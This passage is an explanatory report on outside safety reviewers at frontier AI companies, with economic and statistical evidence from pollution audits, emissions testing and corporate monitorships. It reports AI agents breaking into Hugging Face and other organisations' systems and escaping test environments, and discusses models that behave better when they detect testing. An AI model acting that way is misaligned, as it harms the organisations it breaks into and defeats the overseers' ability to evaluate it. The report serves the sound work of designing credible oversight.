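# Outside Safety Reviewers at AI Companies: What Makes Them Credible and Effective

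## Outside safety reviewers and why AI companies began to appoint them

An outside safety reviewer is a person or organisation outside a company that examines whether the company works safely, obeys the law or keeps its own promises. Banks, factories and companies that have settled criminal cases have had such reviewers for decades. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, had let outsiders test some of their products for some time, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not begin to bring them into their offices until 2026.

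Outside reviewers are needed because the public cannot see how an AI company's model behaved in training, what internal tests found, or whether staff followed the safety rules the company advertises. The company cannot publish everything, either. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the material would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The public therefore has to rely on someone with inside access, whom the company usually chooses.

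OpenAI and Anthropic began appointing outside safety reviewers after their AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that by 31 July Anthropic had searched 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. On 26 August researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an investigation of the OpenAI incident. In September Anthropic promised evaluators lasting, employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made a similar pledge, and both companies signed a White House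 accord that commits them to outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations, one of them due to start in early December.

People disagree sharply about the purpose of outside reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify any promise a company makes about the pace of AI development. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that passage and replies that the plan is weak enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did anything when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks it fell short of Altman's pledge. The disagreement is more about the conditions under which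 reviewers work than about the reviewers themselves.

### Monitors, auditors, evaluators and investigators

Auditors, evaluators and monitors do different jobs, but the signatories of the White House accord promised "auditors or evaluators" as if the two were interchangeable.

A monitor is an outsider placed in a company for a fixed term under a settlement or court order. The company pays the monitor, who reports to a government body or a court. In 2008, Siemens, the German engineering group, took on a monitor for four years after it admitted breaking the American law against bribing foreign officials.

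An auditor checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion. For example, an accounting firm compares a company's yearly accounts with the accounting rules and signs a statement on whether they comply. Without a standard there is little to audit, which is a problem for AI. In September, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no standards for such work yet existed.

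An evaluator tests AI models or assesses their risks, with or without a fixed standard. For example, three METR staff assessed one part of Anthropic's own account of the dangers its models pose (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

A post-incident investigator works backwards from one failure. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on site at OpenAI reconstructing what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

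An embedded reviewer works inside the company over a period of time, with access close to that of an employee. Reviewers in more than one of these jobs can be embedded.

### How a corporate monitorship runs

Much of the evidence about outside reviewers comes from corporate monitors in the United States. The fullest description of their work is *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (Ford and Hess, 2009). Ford and Hess counted at least 44 monitorships under the US Department of Justice, almost all from 2003 or later. They interviewed 20 people by telephone, nearly half of them former monitors and the rest mainly regulators and compliance consultants. Nobody from a monitored company took part, so their account reflects the supervisors' side.

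Prosecutors who believe that a company has broken the law can charge it, settle with it, or pursue only the individuals responsible. A criminal charge may destroy the company. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose indictment put 28,000 employees out of work. A settlement lets prosecutors demand reform without destroying the company, and it usually takes one of two forms.

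Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges in court but do not pursue them while the company meets agreed conditions. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can proceed with those charges, add others, and use the statement of facts filed with the court as an admission against the company. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges, and the two sides keep the agreement themselves instead of filing it with a court. Either kind of agreement may include a monitor, and so may a guilty plea, as it did at Siemens.

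Under current policy, as summarised in Mondaq's *Think compliance got easier*, prosecutors should impose a monitor only where they cannot expect the company to build an effective compliance programme, or to prevent a repeat, without outside help. A compliance programme is the set of controls, training and reporting channels a company uses to try to keep its staff within the law. Galeotti (2025), *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, sets out the detailed procedure. According to Morgan Lewis's *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), the memorandum's most notable changes include limits on cost and regular meetings between company, monitor and prosecutors.

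After signing the agreement, the parties select a monitor through the process it sets out, and the company hires and pays the monitor. The monitor draws up a work plan, studies what the organisation needs, watches it carry out the reforms and tests whether they work, while reporting to the government. This usually takes 18 to 36 months and ends when the monitor and the government decide that the company has met the terms. Outsiders rarely see the reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which also uses monitors, refused requests for copies in 2006 and 2008, generally arguing that disclosure would interfere with ongoing enforcement.

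Several of the people Ford and Hess interviewed said that "nobody wants a monitor", because of the disruption. Companies accept one because the alternative is worse. AI companies are in a different position, since Anthropic and OpenAI invited their reviewers in. That may well make for better cooperation, but neither company faces a suspended criminal charge if its relationship with a METR evaluator breaks down.

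### Credible and effective are different things

A review is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe its findings, and effective if it changes what the company does. A review can be either one without the other.

Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November. It will help monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. The work will be effective if those researchers fix many faults on Goodfire's advice. But the public will see only what Goodfire publishes along the way, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the training runs are now safe.

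In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues took no fee, published their methods and limitations at length, and marked most of the places where OpenAI had removed material. Their work had some influence, since OpenAI drew on it for its own report. But their remit did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so even a reader who accepted all their findings about what the agents did would not learn whether the company had fixed anything.

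### Eight questions to ask of any review

The monitors in Ford and Hess's study all placed great weight on staying within the bounds of their agreement. That is proper, but it means that whoever negotiates the agreement decides in advance much of what the reviewer can find. A reader can phrase these conditions, the terms of engagement, as eight questions.

1. Appointment: who chose the reviewer, and who approved the individual staff?
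2. Pay: who pays, and what else does the reviewer receive or hope for?
3. Removal: who can end the work early or decline to renew it?
4. Scope: who decided which questions, systems and dates the review covers?
5. Access: what can the reviewer see, and who rules on requests for more?
6. Reporting line: to whom must the reviewer deliver the findings?
7. Publication: what reaches the public, and who can delay it or cut it?
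8. Follow-up: who checks afterwards whether the company acted?

Together, the answers help distinguish a genuine review from a reputational one. In a genuine review, the reviewer could reach an unwelcome conclusion and the company could not hide it. A reputational review gives the company credit for openness whatever the reviewer finds. Critics of corporate compliance programmes have similarly long complained that some are "window dressing" that may still earn a company a lighter sentence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

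Who appoints the reviewers matters because a company that can choose among them can choose a lenient one, and reviewers who want more work know this. OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood to look into the Hugging Face attack, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A company may also have a say over individual members of a review team. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the conditions under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but OpenAI is applying them to people who will review its own work.

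Pay is the most obvious source of pressure. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluators who work inside Anthropic, and that the AI company conceded when it announced the deal that pooled or government money would be better. METR and Transluce take no fees from OpenAI, although METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its investigation, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Refusing a fee does not end a reviewer's dependence on the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the independence rules one group of evaluators wrote for itself overlook pending job offers and cannot deal with the hope of being invited back.

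The evaluators themselves provide direct evidence for that last worry. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again, and this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and nothing in the footnote suggests that they softened a finding, but it does show that evaluators can feel this pressure even when companies pay them no fee.

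A company's power to remove a reviewer can also influence the reviewer even if the company never uses it. Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw at will any authority METR has over it. A monitor appointed under a settlement is better protected, because a company that removed one in breach of the settlement would risk the prosecution it had settled to avoid.

The scope of an investigation can determine its result. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but its teams had noticed agents behaving unexpectedly and breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. How staff interpreted those early signs is arguably the more important question about the company, and the investigators had no mandate to ask it. They had six days to review more than 70,000 agent messages and files,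 so some limit was unavoidable, but readers should consider which limit was chosen.

Reviewers also differ in how much access they get. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". A reviewer in that position can catch bad reasoning, but will struggle to catch a fact that the company left out. At OpenAI, Transluce may request more material as its work proceeds. OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this is not employee-level access. Altman had promised that level of access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that.

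The reporting line determines whether bad news reaches someone able and willing to act on it. A monitor reports to the government, whereas Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is much better than reporting to the managers whose work it is assessing, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

Descriptions of the same arrangement differ most on publication. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that Anthropic would be unable to silence its six METR evaluators. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right, because Anthropic gave up its veto but kept a narrower right to remove information before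 a report appears. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked all of Jurkovic and colleagues' review but cut nothing, which readers know because the reviewers were free to tell them. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI as essential to that work. Such a right cannot restore missing evidence, but it lets readers take the gap into account. The gap will be large for Transluce, which is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally and that nobody outside can test.

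Follow-up gets the least attention in the AI agreements. A monitor stays on while the company carries out its reforms, and the government has to be satisfied before the appointment ends. Without a similar arrangement, an AI company can welcome a critical report and then do nothing about it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. A broader assessment would be welcome, but it might not check whether OpenAI fixed the problems found in the first one.

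## Theory and experiments on reviewers paid by the companies they review

The eight questions are based on the assumption that the terms of engagement influence what reviewers report. Economists have explained why they would, and a few researchers have measured how much they do. Nearly all of the measurements come from factories and cars, but this section covers them in some detail because in one case researchers changed the terms on which auditors worked and then compared the auditors' reports with independent readings.

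### Collusion between the reviewer and the company

A safety review involves three parties. The public, or a government acting for it, wants to know how a company behaves but cannot see for itself. The company knows and may prefer not to tell. The reviewer can find out, at some cost, and reports to the public. Economists call these parties the principal, the agent and the supervisor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal version 1986) set out the standard model of what goes wrong among them. Its central theme is that coalitions can badly damage the way an organisation works, and the relevant coalition here is between the supervisor and the agent.

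In the model, an agent does a job for the principal. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the principal sees only the result. An agent with an easy job wants the principal to think it is hard, because the agent can then do less for the same reward. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is, and cannot forge this proof but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. If the proof would hurt the agent, the agent will pay the supervisor up to the value of the secret to hide it. To prevent this bribe, the principal must either pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent would pay to hide it, or make the secret less valuable to the agent. Both remedies are costly, so a supervisor who might be corrupt is worth less to the principal than an honest one, even if no bribe is ever paid.

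Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add another kind of deal, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. This is arguably harder to detect, since a supervisor who never looked has no evidence to suppress. In their model, the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Reviewing a frontier AI company is slow and expensive, so an understanding that the reviewer won't look too hard may be a more realistic worry than an agreement to lie.

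In Tirole's model the principal hires the supervisor, but in most audit markets the company under review does the hiring. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that they know of no market in which the audited party does not hire the auditor directly. That is slightly too strong, because some retailers pay for audits of their suppliers' factories, but it describes the normal arrangement. Companies also pay the monitors they accept in settlements with US prosecutors. A company that hires its own auditor can reward leniency by hiring the same auditor the next year, so it doesn't need to pay a secret bribe.

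### When shading a report pays

To shade a report is to make it kinder to the company than the evidence warrants. A simple condition describes when a reviewer who cares only about money gains by doing so:

r × V > q × S

Here r is how much a candid report raises the reviewer's chance of losing future work, V is the value of that work, q is the chance that somebody catches a false report, and S is the penalty the reviewer then suffers. The left side is what the reviewer can expect to save by shading the report, and the right side is what the reviewer can expect to lose.

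As an invented example, suppose that candour raises the chance of losing future work by 40 percentage points (r = 0.4), that the work is worth $5 million, that a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered (q = 0.05), and that discovery would cost the reviewer $10 million. On average, shading the report would then save the reviewer $2 million in future work and cost $0.5 million through discovery.

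Suppose a government assigns reviewers at random, so the company's opinion of a reviewer doesn't affect who gets the next job. Then r falls to 0, and a reviewer can only lose by shading. If instead the company still chooses the reviewer but a second team repeats some of the work, these back-checks might raise q to 0.25.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Expected saving from shading | Expected penalty | Does shading pay? |
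|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, few checks | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes, by $1.5 million |
| Random assignment only | $0 | $0.5 million | No, by $0.5 million |
| Back-checks only | $2 million | $2.5 million | No, by $0.5 million |
| Random assignment and back-checks | $0 | $2.5 million | No, by $2.5 million |

Random assignment and back-checks work equally well here only because of the numbers chosen. If the future work were worth $10 million instead of $5 million, a reviewer facing only back-checks would go back to shading, since the expected gain of $4 million would exceed the expected penalty of $2.5 million. Random assignment would still remove the motive. Back-checks also need a penalty, because a reviewer who loses nothing when caught has no reason to fear a second team. A higher penalty can make up for weak detection, but it has to be very large. With q at 0.05 and the future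 work worth $5 million, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

The condition leaves several things out. Many reviewers would not slant a report, whatever they were offered. A company might offer the reviewer a separate favour, which would add to the left-hand side even under random assignment. The money a reviewer saves by skipping work also belongs on the left-hand side. And r reaches 0 only if the company cannot reward the reviewer in some other way, such as with a job.

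For an unpaid reviewer, such as METR at OpenAI, V is largely the value of future access, because a reviewer shut out of the leading companies would lose its research material and much of its influence. But an unpaid reviewer has little to offer except a reputation for independence, so S may be large too. To bring r down to 0, it would need access that the company could not withdraw.

### The experiment in Gujarat

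Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996, when its High Court concluded that government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a yearly report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

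Before the study began, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and it looks very much as though they were paid to do so.

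The researchers worked with the board on all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the average cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
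3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would fall.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

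Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. Those visits did not affect anyone's pay. They gave the researchers independent measurements to compare with the auditors' reports for both groups, which studies of auditing usually lack.

Under the old rules, the auditors' readings differed widely from the colleges'. For suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Many auditors apparently invented figures that would pass without looking unusual.

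Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants met the standard. The share was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, reducing false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued at plants under the new rules, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

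Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. Firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new rules. Comparing each firm's readings directly with the back-checks also suggests that firms reported more accurately under the new rules, though this estimate is less precise. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Anyone deciding whether to trust an AI evaluator should therefore examine its contract at least as closely as its staff.

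Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, the average at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A handful of very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

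The share of readings within the legal limit, however, rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, probably because the board rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found less than one and a half times the permitted level, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the permitted level. Honest reports changed conduct mainly where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. The reviewers whom AI companies have invited in have no comparable regulator to act on their findings, so the Gujarat result is much better evidence that reform can make reviews credible than that it can make them effective.

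The study cannot identify which part of the package produced the effects. Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and a fee nearly double what other plants were paying all began together. Only pay for accuracy began later, at the start of 2010. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise it separately, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy. Auditors at plants under the old rules became more accurate after a recent surprise visit to one of their clients, presumably because they realised that more might follow.

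Duflo and colleagues suspect that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, so back-checks alone provide weak incentives. If nobody checks the audits, a randomly assigned auditor can keep the larger fee without doing the work, or take money from the plant. And if the fee is less than the measurements cost, randomly assigned auditors can't afford to do honest work. Either reform was enough by itself in the worked example because the invented reviewer stood to lose $10 million. But the Gujarat auditors had no stated penalty in the first year, only the possibility that the board would strike them off or that the researchers would not use them again.

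The experiment also lasted only two years. The researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, in which case somebody would have to check the back-checkers. They roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but warn that these numbers are far from definitive.

### Car testers and factory auditors

The auditors in Gujarat worked in one small part of India's economy, but two much larger sets of records suggest that the problem also exists elsewhere. Neither set comes from an experiment.

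Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests by 11,423 private garages and other stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. They describe the market in Tirole's terms, with the state as principal, the testing station as supervisor and the car's owner as agent. A station that passes a car gets to keep a customer rather than collect a bribe, and repairs and servicing on some cars cost over $2,000 a year. The state fixes the price of the test, so stations cannot compete on that, and customers mostly want a pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. This is about as close as anyone comes to observing r directly.

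Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars, as we would expect if the fear of losing customers makes stations lenient. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of roughly 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points in the chance of a pass, depending on which features of the car and neighbourhood the researchers took into account. Only 7% of cars fail, so even the lower figure means that with one more competitor nearby, about one in every 100 cars that should fail passes instead.

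Pass rates might be higher in crowded areas for reasons other than leniency, and Bennett and colleagues try to rule these out. Some stations test only the vehicles of a single fleet, such as a city's police cars, so they don't compete for customers. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby (if anything, they fell). The rules also let cars from before the 2001 model year take the test with two of their internal monitors not yet reset, while newer cars could have only one. This made it harder for a mechanic to wipe a fault from a newer car's memory just before the test. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars, where leniency was easier to disguise, and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

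New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones, perhaps because three-quarters of them closed within two years and they badly needed customers. That is a little worrying for AI evaluation, where many reviewers are young organisations with few possible clients. New York State officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on testing stations in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. The chance of being caught (q) and the penalty (S) were therefore both clearly above zero, yet competition was still associated with leniency. The study's weakness is that nobody retested the cars, so the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates, whereas the Gujarat team had independent readings.

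The other records come from factories. Large retailers and brands usually require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and they use private auditors to check. The checks can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a well-known labour standard, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, recount that case and then analyse 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by a single auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. (The researchers grouped suppliers with agents and other intermediaries, whose interests are similar.)

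This is weaker evidence than random assignment of payers would have provided. But the statistical model uses several audits of each factory, so it does not simply compare good factories with bad ones. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that they based the decision on a factory's record. As in New York, the researchers had no second measurement, so they could count only the violations that auditors recorded, not the ones that auditors missed or left out.

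Auditors also reported fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues give two possible reasons: returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers, or they may keep looking at the problems they noticed last time and overlook new ones. This is a drawback of embedding reviewers, because a reviewer who stays for months will develop both the friendships and the habits. However, a newcomer can spend the whole visit working out how the company is organised. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may be better in complex settings, where an auditor has to learn a lot about a client. A fixed term that the company cannot renew might keep some of the benefits of both long and short assignments, though none of these studies tested that.

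These two explanations for the returning auditors reflect a larger disagreement about how bias arises. The condition with r, V, q and S describes a reviewer who calculates. Some psychologists think instead that an auditor closely involved with a client cannot remain impartial even with the best intentions. If they are right, threatening penalties would do little good, and only cutting the tie would help. The Gujarat package fits either view, since it cut the tie and changed the incentives at the same time. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence for calculation, because pay changed on that date and the relationships did not. Short and colleagues also find that teams with less training report fewer violations, a reminder that some auditors miss violations because they do not know where to look, rather than out of greed or friendship.

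### How far AI risk resembles smoke

A back-check is useful if two competent people who measure the same thing get roughly the same answer. The auditors and the engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same technology and procedures at the same pipes and chimneys, and the law set the limit. Because pollution varies from day to day, a single mismatch proved little, but a consistent gap between an auditor's readings and the colleges' was very unlikely to have an innocent explanation.

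Some of what an AI reviewer reports is also on record, so a second team with the same access could check it. This includes whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, whether a manager approved a release before the results came in, and what a model did during a particular test. But random back-checks are more likely to miss serious AI incidents than violations in Gujarat, because the incidents are much rarer. More than 40% of the colleges' readings at plants under the old rules were over the limit, so a random fifth of readings contained plenty of violations. Anthropic's 141,006 test runs yielded break-ins at three organisations. If, for illustration, exactly three runs contained a break-in, a back-check of a random 20% of the runs would miss all three about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A back-checker would do better to concentrate on suspicious runs, or to search the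 whole set again by a different method.

Other findings have no agreed true value. A reviewer may have to say how likely a model is to deceive its developers, or whether a set of safeguards is good enough. Two honest teams can look at the same evidence and disagree, with no measurement to settle the matter, and later events may not settle it either. If one team puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 10%, a year without a disaster is compatible with both. A back-check can reveal that reviewers disagree, which is useful to know, but it cannot show that one of them filed a false report. Linking pay to the back-check would do harm, because it would reward reviewers for guessing what the other team will write.

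In the condition, the chance of exposure, q, is close to zero for judgements of this sort. With the invented figures from before, if q fell to 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter shading. No nonprofit evaluator could pay that, and a court would be unlikely to impose it for an opinion. The remaining option is to reduce r by taking away the company's power to choose and dismiss its reviewer. Independent appointment therefore matters more for a judgement about risk than for a measurement of emissions. The New York results give this some support, because competition corrupted the tests that left room for manipulation but hardly affected the stricter ones, and a risk assessment leaves far more room for manipulation than any emissions test.

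Factory audits are an intermediate case. The auditors in the supply-chain study answered yes-or-no questions about concrete matters, such as whether an exit was locked, yet the number of violations they recorded still depended on who the auditors were and who paid them. Breaking AI reviews into checklists would make them easier to back-check, but would not by itself make the answers reliable.

When there is no true value to compare a reviewer's report with, an overseer can sometimes create one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the supervisor reports it. For an AI company, a government body could plant a known fault in a set of test records and see whether the reviewer reports it. A reviewer who could not tell planted faults from real ones would take a risk by not reporting any one of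 them. This would test honesty and competence together, but it would not measure how well the reviewer weighs faults that everyone can already see.

Repeating a measurement also doesn't help when the thing being measured behaves differently under test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that could detect laboratory tests and change how the car ran. A second, honest laboratory would have got the same wrong result as the first. An AI model that recognised tests and behaved better in them would likewise mislead both an evaluator and a back-checker, even if both reported honestly. The obvious precaution is to examine the model in ordinary use as well as in tests, but companies may be slower to grant the access this requires.

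The Gujarat reform would also be hard to copy in practice. The researchers had 42 audit firms to work with in the first year, most of them small and able to do much the same job. Only a few organisations can evaluate frontier AI models, they specialise in different things, and only a few companies need them. A random draw from such a small pool would often pick the wrong specialist, and a company might still influence who gets into the pool. A small market could help in one way, because well-known reviewers have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle, but note that recent American experience suggests even a very concentrated audit market does not keep reports reliable without a regulator overseeing it.

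## Statistical studies of whether monitors reduce misconduct

In Gujarat, honest audits changed conduct mainly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator. Prosecutors back corporate monitors in the United States, so monitors should be able to reform companies if any outside reviewers can. In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) ran what they believe was the first statistical test of whether monitors do. They concluded that companies broke the law less while a monitor was on site but returned to their previous behavior after the monitor left. Both findings need some qualification.

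### 193 settlements and 59 monitors

Gallo and colleagues collected 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with companies listed on US stock markets between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. Companies without a monitor also risked prosecution if they broke their agreements, and most of them had to improve their compliance programmes. The study therefore measures what a monitor adds to a settlement, not the effect of the settlement as a whole.

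To count later misconduct, the researchers used Violation Tracker, a database from the nonprofit Good Jobs First that records penalties from 47 federal agencies. It yielded 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019, an average of 46 per company. The median was only 20, because a few companies had hundreds. (The researchers left out Alpha Natural Resources, which had 3,840 on its own.)

Prosecutors tended to assign monitors in the worse cases, so simply comparing companies with and without monitors would make monitors seem less effective than they are. A company that reported its own wrongdoing was about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. Companies with the largest penalties were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to get one than those with the smallest. Monitors were also more common where the settlement required changes to the board or extensive cooperation, and less common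 where the board already had many independent directors. A company's size, debt and profitability made no clear difference.

Gallo and colleagues dealt with this by using difference-in-differences. Suppose monitored companies went from ten violations a year to six after settling, while unmonitored companies went from eight to seven. The first group's drop of four minus the second group's drop of one gives an estimated effect of three fewer violations a year. This estimate can be valid even if the monitored companies started out worse, but only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without monitors, which nobody can observe. The usual check is whether the groups had similar trends beforehand, and there was no visible difference in the six years before the settlements.

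The calculation compares each company with its own past record. It also adjusts for years when penalties were common everywhere and for changes in factors such as a company's size and profits.

### How far violations fell, and whether they rose again

While the monitor was on site, monitored companies had 18 to 25% fewer violations than we would expect based on the unmonitored companies. The range comes from nine versions of the calculation, eight of which allow for some other settlement requirement.

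Gallo and colleagues translate this into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which is too high. They applied the percentages to the average of 46 violations per company, but those accumulated over 20 years, and the average monitorship lasted 31 months. If violations came at a steady rate, the average company would have about six in 31 months, and a monitor would prevent one or perhaps one and a half of them. At the median company, a monitor would prevent less than one.

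The researchers repeated the calculation with several other comparison groups. They published the results as logarithms, which convert to the following percentages.

| Comparison | Monitor on site | After the monitor left |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% fewer violations | 3–10% fewer |
| Companies matched on size, penalty, board and self-reporting | 23–25% fewer | 10–14% fewer |
| Unmonitored companies reweighted to resemble monitored ones | 25–32% fewer | Between 9% fewer and 2% more |
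| Companies matched on the wording of their settlements | 18–19% fewer | About 2% fewer |

None of the results in the last column is clearly different from zero, and Gallo and colleagues write that violations returned to their earlier levels after the monitor left. In the simplest version of the calculation, the margin of error runs from 6% to 37% fewer violations during the monitorship, and from about 26% fewer to 12% more in the years after it. The best guess is that most of the improvement disappeared, but we cannot rule out from these data that a good part of it lasted.

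The effects of some other settlement requirements seem to have lasted better. Companies that had to reform their accounting or financial controls had about 26% fewer violations after the settlement ended than companies that did not. For companies that had to change their boards, for instance by adding independent directors or a new committee, the reduction was about 15%, though this estimate is less certain. Both patterns also appear in the matched and reweighted comparisons, and also having a monitor made no detectable difference to either. Prosecutors did not assign these reforms at random, so the reforms may not be the cause. A lasting effect is still plausible, because a new board committee can keep working after the settlement ends and the monitor leaves.

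### Whether the monitors caused the fall

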